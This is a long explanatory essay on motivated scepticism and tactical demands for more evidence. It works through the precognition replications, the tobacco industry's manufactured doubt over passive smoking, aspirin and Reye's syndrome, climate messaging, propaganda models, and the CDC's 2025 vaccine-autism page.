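The uneven scrutiny is much better supported. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found it in essays on two controversial issues, and Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and work harder to refute them. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda proposed that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a reasonable-looking justification for it. It is easy to justify rejecting a study,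 since nearly every study has real flaws. The objections are therefore often sound, so an outsider can't detect motivated scepticism by checking whether they are.

### When discounting a study is rational

The ratings in the death penalty experiment are not proof of bias either. A surprising result is a reason to doubt the method that produced it, just as someone whose bathroom scales show a loss of ten kilograms overnight should suspect the scales. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and that 80% of studies are sound and get the right answer nine times in ten, while the rest are right half the time. The reader should raise the chance that a study is sound from 80% to 87% if it finds deterrence, and lower it to 59% if it finds none. A reader who is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder should do the opposite. Two unbiased people can therefore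 disagree about which study is better.

But the unwelcome study should still lower the reader's belief in deterrence from 90% to 66%. An equally good study supporting deterrence should then bring it back to 90%, and no higher. On these assumptions, it is reasonable for the reader to rate the two studies differently, but not to end up more convinced than before.

Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that people can evaluate evidence without bias and still polarise. This could happen if the two sides already have different information that affects how they should interpret a study. Polarisation alone is therefore not proof of bias, although their argument does not show that the people in any particular experiment were unbiased.

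A common mistake is to use the same belief twice. Someone may dismiss ten studies because they contradict a well-established view, then cite the lack of good studies against that view as further support for it. The studies were dismissed because of the view, so dismissing them can't add support for it.

### Isolated demands for rigor

In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander named the habit of setting very high standards only when convenient. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step in the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Heraclitus tells ranchers that a cow changes constantly, so it is no longer the cow they bought and anyone may take it. But when he returns to the bank for his money, he expects the banker to recognise him as the same person who deposited it.

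As a scientific example, Alexander imagines a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. A team finds that a minimum wage helps the economy, with a p-value below 0.05. The Czar asks for 0.01. The team achieves that, and he objects that the study was only correlational. Every country then agrees to split itself in half for a ten-year randomised trial, which also finds a benefit, and he worries about publication bias. Finally, someone reports a non-significant trend towards harm in six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the debate over.

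Each of his objections is reasonable, so we can only see the problem by comparing how he treats the two sides. Similarly, in medicine, someone excited by a study in which a supplement cured cancer may dismiss twenty studies that found no effect by saying that the researchers could have been biased or randomised patients badly. But the study that reported a cure could equally have had these flaws.

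One can test an accusation of double standards by finding another claim that the critic accepts, about as surprising as the disputed one and about as harmful to get wrong. If the critic accepted it on much weaker evidence, the accusation is fair. It is unfair if the critic is equally strict about everything. Alexander, for example, has no quarrel with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who responds to everything by complaining that it isn't rigorous enough. The accusation is also unfair if the claims differ enough in probability, or in the harm an error would do, to explain the difference in standards.

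The size of the difference in standards matters. The Czar might reply that economic theory predicts harm from a minimum wage, so a finding of harm is less surprising than a finding of benefit. That could justify asking for somewhat less evidence of harm. But a non-significant trend in six restaurants is hardly any more likely if the minimum wage is harmful than if it isn't, so it could settle the question only for someone who was already nearly certain. The Czar would have to admit that he is relying on the theory and defend his confidence in it.

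A critic who makes an isolated demand may still have found a real flaw. Publication bias is still a problem even if a hypocrite points it out. The right response is to apply the objection to the six restaurants as well.

### Precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains on a computer screen hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after they had guessed. They were right in 53.1% of the 1,560 trials with erotic pictures, with a p-value of 0.01, but did no better than chance with other pictures.

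Most psychologists did not believe the reported finding of precognition, even though many accepted ordinary findings with similar p-values. Believers in precognition could reasonably ask whether this was an isolated demand for rigor. The data were at most about 19 times as likely if people have precognition as if they were guessing. Evidence that strong would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 95%, but would raise a one-in-a-million chance only to about one in 50,000. Precognition would require effects to come before their causes, so a very low starting probability is easy to defend, and the stricter standard was fair.

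The accusation had some merit, though. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* describes how Bem used the same procedures and statistics as many other social psychologists. If those methods could produce evidence for something psychologists thought impossible, they could also produce evidence for plausible but false claims, and nobody would have been suspicious. Bem's paper and a major fraud case helped persuade psychologists to raise their standards for everyone.

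Further studies did not settle the argument. A 2016 meta-analysis by Bem and colleagues included 14 such studies with 863 participants and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.21). Sceptics attributed the effect to publication bias and flexible analysis. When Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues ran a preregistered replication and found no effect, Bem objected to the pictures they had used.

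The Transparent Psi Project tried to get past this by having both sides agree on the test first. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, recruited a panel of 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who did not. Bem was one of them. The panel reviewed the plan twice, approved the changes from the original experiment (including a new set of pictures), and agreed on what the project would conclude from each possible result:

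- Precognition: a very wide confidence interval (99.75% at the first analysis) lies entirely above 50% correct guesses, and three Bayes factors with different assumptions each favour precognition by more than 25 to 1.
- Guessing: the interval lies entirely below 51%, and all three Bayes factors favour guessing by more than 25 to 1.
- Inconclusive: anything else, after a maximum of 136,080 trials.

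The panel also approved the wording of the conclusion for each outcome. A journal accepted the plan before any data existed, and the software posted the data publicly as they came in, so nobody could quietly drop an inconvenient session.

Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials. The interval around that rate ran from 49.1% to 50.7%, and at the first opportunity the result met every condition for concluding that people were guessing. The experiment had a better than 95% chance of detecting a true success rate of 51%, so it would almost certainly have detected the 53.1% that Bem reported. But if the effect were tiny, with a true rate of 50.2%, the project would more often than not have concluded that people were guessing.

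Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, then ran three more replications online, using the procedures that the panel had approved:

| Study | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 |

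None of the studies found precognition. In Study 1, people oddly guessed slightly worse than chance. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so they registered it as a prediction for Study 2, which confirmed it. In many fields that would be enough to claim a discovery, but they ran a larger Study 3, and the effect disappeared. Its 95% interval runs from about 49.9% to 50.3%, which excludes the rate in Study 2. Walleczek and colleagues think a statistical fluke or some error in the method is the more plausible explanation. Demanding more proof was worthwhile here, and the researchers did so for a result that would have been far more exciting than their final one.

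### Setting the standard before the result

The project suggests a remedy for motivated scepticism that also works on a smaller scale. Before looking at a study's result, readers can decide whether its methods are good enough and what result would change their minds in each direction. If they already know the result, they can imagine the same study with the opposite finding and ask whether its flaws would seem as serious. Lord and colleagues built this comparison into their experiment by attaching the same methods to opposite findings. If readers would judge the flaws differently, a difference in probability or in the consequences of error should explain why, and they should be able to say roughly how large that difference is.

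After Kekecs and colleagues published their result, an outside auditor, James Kennedy, found that they had not fully followed their own plan. They had promised to track changes to the software on an independent website throughout the experiment, but had recorded only the starting version there. One of the original auditors also had ties to a participating laboratory. In a correction, Kekecs and colleagues accepted that these lapses were unlikely to matter much for a negative result, but that some of them could have cast doubt on a positive one.

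This is defensible, although it looks like a double standard and a believer might point out that a sceptic could have tampered with the software too. If the result had been positive, readers would have had to choose between precognition and a fault in the experiment, and a fault would have been the more likely explanation even if the chance of one was small. The actual result of 49.89% needs no special explanation. The lapses were equally bad either way, so it would have been wrong to call them trivial after one result and scandalous after the other.

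Agreeing on the standard beforehand did not end the debate. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* reports several objections:

- The statistician Andrew Gelman declined to take part. He argued that preregistration does not fix small effects and poor measurements, and that there would be a 5% chance of a significant result by luck, causing more confusion. The final design largely dealt with the second point, since its chance of wrongly supporting precognition was below 0.02%.
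- Patrizio Tressoldi, an Italian psychologist who ran one of the laboratories, argued that the project should have used specially selected people in altered states of consciousness. That may be worth testing, but Bem's participants were ordinary students in an ordinary state. If this is a reason to discount the failure, it should have been a reason to be surprised by the original success.
- Dean Radin, a parapsychologist, argued that obsessively strict preregistration and record-keeping are unsuitable for subtle psychological effects.

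Radin's objection is the hardest to answer with another experiment, because if careful recording makes precognition disappear, no careful study could count against it. But careful recording also removes the errors that could have produced the positive results, so Radin would need some other way to tell whether those results came from precognition or from errors.

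## How has the call for more study been used to delay?

Most people who demand extra proof of an unwelcome conclusion probably think they are just being careful, but some companies have done it deliberately to cause delay. Tobacco is the best-documented case because lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents. Historians can now compare what the companies told the public with what they said privately.

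### The tobacco industry's plan

In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year, doctors in New York showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. PBS's *A Council of War* describes how the industry responded. On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. With the help of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In a memo nine days later, Hill & Knowlton called the link with cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

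The companies announced the committee in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. They argued, as the industry would for decades, that lung cancer had many possible causes, that experts disagreed about them, that nobody had proved smoking was one, and that the same statistics could implicate many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to help pay for research.

This wasn't an absurd position in 1954. Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the time (and later a paid consultant to the industry), suspected that some people had genes that both made them want to smoke and gave them cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, so a gene that explained all of the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found anything like it. The evidence had become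 much stronger, but the companies kept saying there was no proof.

They also kept funding research. In a 1978 memo quoted in Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a senior lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that the committee began as "a public relations effort" and had since helped to find scientists who might testify for the industry. From 1966, lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Law firms paid for studies of other possible influences on health, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets.

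Even true results could be useful to the companies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, whose work the committee supported. Hueper showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which helped the companies suggest that something other than cigarettes was to blame.

Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* quotes the best-known summary of this approach, "Doubt is our product", from a tobacco industry memo. The National Education Policy Center's *Mercenary Science* notes that the same memo called doubt "the means of establishing a controversy". A company can keep selling its product as long as the science seems unsettled, so it doesn't need to win the scientific argument to prevent a new law.

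### Passive smoking

Passive smoking suited this approach better because its effect is much smaller. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking Japanese women were more likely to die of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. According to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, an American study published the same year also found a raised risk, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Most studies since then have put the relative risk between 1.1 and 1.5, and few of the early ones were large enough to detect an effect that small. Suppose the true relative risk is 1.25 and researchers compare 100 women who have lung cancer with 200 who don't. If about half of the women live with smokers, the study has only about a 15% chance of a significant result.

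The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified passive smoking as a cause of cancer in 1992. EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* says that 24 of the 30 studies it reviewed found a higher risk among non-smoking women whose husbands had ever smoked, but that only nine of these increases were significant. A vote count would therefore have gone 21 to 9 against an effect. But if passive smoking were harmless, the chance of at least 24 of the 30 studies finding a higher risk would be about 1 in 1,400. With a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of nine or more significant increases would be about 1 in 100,000.

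So luck can't explain the results, but a shared bias might. The industry's best argument was about misclassification. Some women who say they have never smoked are really smokers or former smokers, and smokers tend to marry each other. Suppose this is true of 3% of the supposed non-smokers with smoking husbands and 1.5% of the rest, and that these women have ten times the usual risk. Passive smoking would then appear to have a relative risk of 1.12 even if it were harmless:

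(0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 10) / (0.985 × 1 + 0.015 × 10) ≈ 1.12

This was a serious objection, and the US National Academy of Sciences had already lowered its estimate of the extra risk from about 30% to 25% to allow for such errors. But the industry's own evidence on the point was unreliable. Bero describes a study of Japanese couples that tobacco companies paid for and a tobacco law firm managed. The published paper named only an industry consultant as author. One of the original Japanese researchers, who had kept the data, later reported that the paper left out results that didn't support the argument, and that including them changed the conclusion.

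The industry also blamed publication bias. Bero replies that about 20% of published articles on passive smoking reported non-significant findings, and that these took about two years longer to appear. This shows that journals published some null results, but not that they published enough. Most of the published trials in Literature B were also null, and the treatment was still useless.

Study design is more informative. *Indoor Air Pollution and Lung Cancer Risk*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found an odds ratio of 1.97 in ten studies that asked people with and without lung cancer about their past exposure. Four studies that recorded exposure and then followed people over time gave 1.44, with an interval from 1.19 to 1.74. This suggests bias exaggerates the effect in the first ten studies but does not create it.

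Individual studies still sometimes find no significant effect. *Lung cancer in never-smoking females* describes a study of 76,304 American women that found no significant increase in risk overall. Among women who had lived with smokers for at least 30 years, the risk was 61% higher, with a confidence interval from 0% to 158%. Today it would be fair to say the jury is still out on the exact size of the risk, but not on whether the risk exists.

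Disputing the evidence did cause delay. According to Landman and Glantz (2009), political and administrative tactics that the tobacco company Philip Morris called "sand in the gears" held up EPA's report by two and a half years. A judge rejected the report on procedural grounds in 1998, and its standing remained in doubt until 2002.

### A rule against small risks

Philip Morris also tried to change the standard of proof, according to an analysis of company documents by Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, summarised in UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001). The company promoted a code called "Good Epidemiology Practices", which the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first drafted. Between 1994 and 2000, seemingly independent seminars, all connected to Philip Morris, discussed the code in the United States, Britain, the European Union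 and China.

Much of the code was ordinary good advice, but Philip Morris's version also required officials to disregard any relative risk below 2 as too weak to justify action. Its rival British American Tobacco wanted European law to require a formal method of assessing risks. The company's managers thought this would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" on health grounds. As far as Bero's co-writers knew, the EU never adopted the Philip Morris code.

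It is reasonable to be more suspicious of small relative risks. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden cause would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain a relative risk of 9, but only 1.25 times as common among smokers' wives to explain one of 1.25. A cut-off of 2 also has a legitimate use in some American courts, where a claimant has to show that an exposure more likely than not caused their own illness. If the association is causal, the share of exposed patients who would not otherwise have become ill is roughly:

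(relative risk − 1) / relative risk

The share of exposed patients whose disease was caused by the exposure reaches 50% when the relative risk is 2. At 1.25 it is only 20%, so an individual woman with lung cancer would probably lose her case. But a government deciding whether to restrict smoking needs to know how many people it could protect, and a fifth of exposed patients could be many.

That number also depends on how common the exposure and the disease are:

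share of all cases due to the exposure = p × (relative risk − 1) / (1 + p × (relative risk − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and half the population is exposed to a contributing factor with a relative risk of 1.3. That exposure causes about 13,000 deaths a year. If another disease kills 100 people a year, and 1% of the population is exposed to a factor with a relative risk of 10, that exposure causes about eight deaths a year. The proposed rule would have led to action on the second exposure but not the first.

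In practice the rule would have excluded nearly everything known about passive smoking, including all the pooled estimates above. Fischer and Kraemer's *Meta-analysis of the association between second-hand smoke exposure and ischaemic heart diseases* (2015) also covered stroke and chronic lung disease, and its highest relative risk for both sexes combined was 1.66. Their *Health Impact Assessment for Second-Hand Smoke Exposure in Germany* (2016) attributed about 690,000 cases of heart disease in Germany to passive smoking. The rule would also have excluded the evidence on sunbeds, which raise the risk of melanoma by 75% according to *The disinformation playbook*.

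A cut-off also leaves out everything except the size of the association. Passive smokers inhale many of the same carcinogens as smokers, so it would be surprising if their risk did not rise at all. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* checked whether risk rose with exposure, and compared the measured risk with a prediction based on smokers' risk and on traces of smoke in people's bodies. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, estimates that passive smoking carries about the same lung cancer risk as smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day.

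Another way to keep a question open is to narrow it until no study quite covers it. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes an organisation that opposed a ban on smoking in cars in New Zealand by saying that studies "have not proven" that smoke in a car causes disease. The organisation had a grant from a foundation funded by Philip Morris International. Few researchers would study lung cancer separately for every place where people can breathe smoke.

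### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

A large relative risk doesn't prevent delay either. Reye's syndrome is a rare disease of the brain and liver that mainly affects children recovering from flu or chickenpox, and in the 1980s it killed nearly a third of the American children known to have it. By 1982 studies in Arizona, Ohio and Michigan had linked it to aspirin, and the US government announced that it would require a warning label. Aspirin makers objected that the studies were flawed, and within months the government withdrew the plan and asked for more research.

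The objections had some merit. Parents of a child who became desperately ill might remember giving aspirin more clearly than other parents, or might have given more of it because the child was sicker. The government commissioned a better study. In its pilot stage, 28 of 30 children with Reye's syndrome had taken aspirin or related drugs, compared with 66 of 145 similar children without the syndrome, an odds ratio of about 16. Warning labels became compulsory in 1986. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year between 1987 and 1993.

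The study was worth doing, but the government didn't have to wait for it before warning parents. Parents could have treated fever with paracetamol instead, so a mistaken warning would have done families very little harm, while a correct one could have saved children's lives. Even a fairly small chance that aspirin was to blame would have justified a label. The companies would have lost sales, but that was a poor reason to leave parents uninformed.

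### Demanding certainty

In 2002 Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, wrote a memo advising politicians on how to talk about the environment. He warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled, so Republicans should continue to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He also wrote that the scientific debate was closing against them, so he advised them to emphasise uncertainty while some remained. In 2019 Luntz told a committee of Democratic senators that he had been wrong.

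The sociologist William Freudenburg and colleagues (2008) named this kind of argument in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*. They point out that because most scientific findings are probabilistic, requiring unambiguous evidence before regulators can act lets opponents defeat most regulations or postpone them, often for decades. *Manufactured uncertainty* adds that industries find it easier to debate the science than the policy. A company sounds more reasonable when it questions whether something is harmful than when it objects to the cost of preventing the harm.

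Uncertainty alone does not favour either side. Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* compares two American decisions made on successive days in December 2004. A federal task force could not be sure that prescription drugs imported from Canada would be safe, so it recommended keeping the imports illegal. The Forest Service could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, so it dropped a requirement to study the effects. The task force required proof of safety, while the Forest Service required proof of harm. Both faced uncertainty, so it can't justify the different standards, though different stakes might.

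### Tactics in five campaigns

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five campaigns: by the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, by the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and by scientists around the Marshall Institute, an American think tank that played down climate change. They listed 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every campaign:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies, including over flaws that hardly affect the result
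- recruiting reputable people as supporters
- misrepresenting data, for example by selecting only the favourable part
- using exaggerated or absolute language, such as "sound science" and "junk science"
- influencing government agencies and laws

Goldberg and Vandenberg's evidence does not support their conclusions that these five tactics are the most effective and that they are the strongest signs of manufactured doubt. They chose five campaigns that were already notorious and did not compare them with honest disputes. Sincere critics also attack study designs, look for eminent allies and lobby governments. If they do so as often as insincere critics, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tactics can't help us tell who is sincere.

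Hiding unfavourable results should be more revealing, because honest researchers have less reason to do it. Goldberg and Vandenberg found it in four of the five campaigns. Bero describes a German laboratory that Philip Morris bought in 1970. The laboratory did not publish its finding that the smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

### Misleading people with real studies

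A campaign can mislead people without hiding or falsifying anything. Weatherall and colleagues show this with a computer model in which scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time and B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether B is better or worse. Those who favour B test it on a fixed number of patients in each round, share the results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

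The model also includes policymakers, who do no research and start out doubting B. They hear directly from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results but passes on only those in which B did badly. These results are real, and the policymakers apply Bayes' rule to everything they hear. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

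The number of patients in each trial makes a great deal of difference. In the model, a trial with n patients in which B works for x of them multiplies the odds that B is better by:

(0.55 / 0.45)^(2x − n)

Suppose scientists test B on 400 patients, and a policymaker hears directly about a quarter of the trials. The propagandist passes on every trial from the rest in which B worked for fewer than half of the patients. The figures below show the typical effect on the policymaker's odds (averaged on a logarithmic scale):

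| | 40 trials of 10 patients | 4 trials of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which B works for fewer than half | 26% | 13% |
| Effect of the trials heard about directly | odds × 7.4 | odds × 7.4 |
| Effect of the propagandist's trials | odds ÷ 117 | odds ÷ 1.6 |
| Combined effect | odds ÷ 16 | odds × 4.5 |
| Belief in B, starting from 25% | 2% | 60% |

The policymaker would reach opposite conclusions from the same 400 patients, depending on whether the trials were small or large. Small trials give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from, while large trials often produce none. Pooling all 40 small trials would give the right answer, but only to someone who had seen all of them.

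Weatherall and colleagues also considered a propagandist who runs trials and publishes only the unfavourable ones. The best strategy is again to make the trials as small as possible. With 1,000 patients and one patient per trial, the propagandist could publish about 450 failures and no successes. But sharing other people's results is often more effective, and it is also cheaper and harder to detect. In that version, adding scientists can make policymakers' beliefs less accurate, because the propagandist has more results to choose from.

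A third strategy is to fund scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that help the funder. Weatherall and colleagues mention drugs that steadied the heartbeat and were supposed to prevent deaths. Companies funded studies that measured heart rhythm, which made the drugs look successful, but later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs increased them.

The policymakers in the model are rational only in a limited sense, because they treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample. Someone who knew how the propagandist chose the trials would expect a stream of failures whether B was better or worse, and would give them little weight. The model can't show how much the real tobacco campaign delayed regulation, but it shows that such a campaign could work without fraud. It also suggests a remedy, which is to fund a few large trials or combine small ones before publishing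 them.

### False balance

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime for its own science. Weatherall and colleagues tested the effect of balanced reporting by replacing the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round.

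Policymakers still reached the truth eventually, because the results in favour of the better treatment were slightly stronger on average. But they got there more slowly, and balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random did. With ten-patient trials and a 55% success rate, two opposing results shift a reader's beliefs only about a quarter as far as two random ones.

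Something similar happened with climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans were contributing to global warming and that natural variation explained all of it. Equal attention was easier to defend in 1988 than in 2002 because the evidence became much stronger in between. It would be better to report how much evidence each side has.

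### In defence of dissent

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that attacking dissent does harm even when some of it is dishonest. They doubt that anyone can reliably identify bad-faith dissent. Scientists who see critics denounced as industry stooges may keep legitimate doubts to themselves, and the public may then have less reason to trust a consensus. They also think many disputes about science are really about values. Someone who opposes a carbon tax may attack climate research because that seems more respectable than saying the tax isn't worth the cost.

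Researchers do sometimes suffer for unwelcome findings. *Warning*, an article about anti-tobacco activism, describes how Michael Siegel, a well-known opponent of smoking, lost other campaigners' support after trying to correct their misuse of research. James Enstrom's 2003 study found no significant link between passive smoking and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he complains of a long campaign to discredit him.

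Enstrom's study received tobacco industry funding, which is a reason to check the work but doesn't make the result wrong. The study's confidence interval for lung cancer risk in women ran from 28% lower to 37% higher, so it was compatible with both no effect and the 25% increase that others had estimated. Critics could have pointed this out without discussing Enstrom's motives.

Funding matters more when someone else has chosen the evidence for us. Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry's reviewers would probably have reached that conclusion whatever the evidence, so their conclusion should hardly change anyone's mind. An argument that readers can check, like the one about misclassification, is just as good whoever makes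 it.

Open dissent can also be plainly mistaken. The National Association of Scholars' *Facts vs. Passion* argues that the harm from passive smoking remains in doubt because only an experiment can establish causation beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody could ethically run one. By that standard, we wouldn't know that smoking causes lung cancer either. That is a good reason to reject the argument, whatever the motive behind it.

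Business groups reply that their opponents manufacture alarm by the same means. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of using advertising and paid experts to frighten people about products. The institute has a stake in the dispute because its supporters are the companies that get sued, but the accusation is sometimes true. In 2005 a federal judge in Texas examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. The same 12 doctors had diagnosed about 9,000 of the claimants, and the judge concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money".

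### Telling a sincere demand from a tactical one

We usually can't see people's motives, and the tobacco documents took about 40 years to come out. It is easier to look at how someone who asks for more research behaves:

- **They say what would satisfy them.** A sincere critic can describe a feasible study and the result that would change their mind. A tactical critic asks for proof in general, or finds a new objection whenever someone meets the old one.
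- **They fund research that could answer the question.** In the 1990s, 70% of the peer-reviewed projects at the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke.
- **They publish what they find.** Someone who says that too little is known should be keen to share unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.
- **They accept cheap precautions in the meantime.** Asking for a better study of Reye's syndrome was reasonable. Opposing a warning label until it was finished was much less so.
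- **They hold their own side to the same standard.** An isolated demand for rigor isn't always tactical, but a tactical demand is nearly always isolated.

A sincere but stubborn scientist may fail some of these tests, and a well-advised company may pass several. If a critic has found a real gap in the evidence, someone should fill it whatever the critic's motives, preferably someone who has nothing to gain from the answer and has agreed in advance to publish it.

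## What does "studies have not ruled it out" show in the case of vaccines and autism?

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced the page with *Autism and Vaccines*, which calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants. According to KVIA, a Texas television station, the change came at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines.

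Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, traces the suspicion that vaccines cause autism largely to a 1998 report on just 12 children. The report concerned the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the journal later retracted it for scientific misconduct. CDC's new argument is mainly about other vaccines.

### The strongest part of CDC's case

"Vaccines do not cause autism" is a claim about every vaccine, but researchers have studied some vaccines more than others. CDC cites official reviews to show this. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no data on whether the whooping cough vaccine of the time caused autism. In 2012 it examined the current vaccine, DTaP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and called the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship". Reviews for another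 federal agency reached the same conclusion in 2014 and 2021.

This is a fair point. The old statement did go further than the direct evidence on DTaP.

But the last three reviews amount to one finding, because the 2014 review relied on the 2012 report and the 2021 review found no new studies. The Institute's 2012 report also judged the evidence "inadequate" for 135 of the 158 pairings (85%) of a vaccine with a possible harm that it considered. Because that verdict was so common, it is little help in judging whether a particular harm is likely. MMR and autism was one of only five pairings for which the Institute thought the evidence favoured rejecting a link.

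CDC also says that health authorities have "ignored" studies supporting a link. For DTaP, the Institute found one such study and explained why it gave the study no weight. The data came from a government system that collects reports of suspected side effects, and the study had no unvaccinated comparison group. Parents and doctors submit these reports when they suspect a vaccine, so the reports can't show whether vaccinated children are more likely to be autistic.

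"Inadequate to accept or reject" is a symmetrical verdict, too. It gives no more support to suspicion of DTaP than to reassurance about it.

### How large an effect of MMR could the studies have missed?

Since no study can rule out every tiny effect, the useful question is how large an effect remains possible. The best-known studies of MMR come from Denmark, where national registers record children's vaccinations and diagnoses. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) studied children born from 1991 to 1998, and Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) studied those born from 1999 to 2010. Both compared children who had received MMR with children who had not. A Cochrane review in 2021 then pooled the evidence:

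| | Children | Relative risk of autism with MMR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | 537,303 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |
| Hviid and colleagues | 657,461 | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.02 |
| Cochrane review | 1,194,764 | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.01 |

The Cochrane estimate for autism comes from two studies, and the number of children in them exactly matches the total of the two Danish cohorts, so the estimate is less independent than it seems. The 138 studies and more than 23 million children cited in Gavi's *Can MMR vaccines cause autism?* are totals for the whole review. In an earlier meta-analysis by Luke Taylor and colleagues (2014), the odds ratio for MMR was 0.84, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.01.

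The upper limit in the 2019 cohort is a 2% increase in risk. About 1% of the children had an autism diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean roughly one extra case for every 5,000 children vaccinated.

That limit accounts only for chance. Parents who notice early signs of autism may put off the vaccine, which would leave more autistic children in the unvaccinated group and make MMR look safer than it is. This could be why the estimates are slightly below 1. If this bias lowered the 2019 result by 10%, the corrected upper limit would be about 1.13, or one extra case per 750 children. Bias could hide a doubling of the risk only if unvaccinated children were more than twice as likely to be autistic for some other reason, even after the researchers had adjusted for the differences they could measure.

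A newer study tries to deal with the timing problem. Dolan reports that Todd Burstain of UW Medicine and colleagues used the records of over 2.5 million children and took account of the age at which children receive the vaccine. They found no association between having MMR before the age of two and an autism diagnosis.

CDC accepts that official reviews found strong evidence of no association with MMR, but it objects that the studies are observational, that Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule, and that an average could hide a vulnerable subgroup. Anjali Jain and colleagues (2015) provide some evidence on the last two points. They studied about 96,000 American children, including some at higher risk because they had an autistic older sibling. In this higher-risk group, the relative risk of autism at age five after two doses of MMR was 0.56, with an interval from 0.31 to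 1.01. MMR surely doesn't halve the risk of autism. The figure is probably low because parents who already have an autistic child notice signs sooner in the next and are more likely to delay the vaccine. Still, the study found no sign of harm in the group where CDC suggests looking for it.

A randomised trial would avoid such biases, but researchers would have to leave children unprotected against measles to run one. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this point in FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*. If the CDC will accept only a trial, no feasible study could satisfy it.

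### The other infant vaccines

CDC says no study supports the claim that any of seven vaccines given in the first year of life does not cause autism. These are DTaP and the vaccines against hepatitis B, Hib (a bacterium that can cause meningitis), polio, pneumococcus, rotavirus and flu. FactCheck.org replies that researchers have studied most of these vaccines, though not necessarily one at a time. Researchers have usually tested whatever explanation was popular at the time: first MMR, then the mercury-based preservative thimerosal, then aluminium and the number of vaccines.

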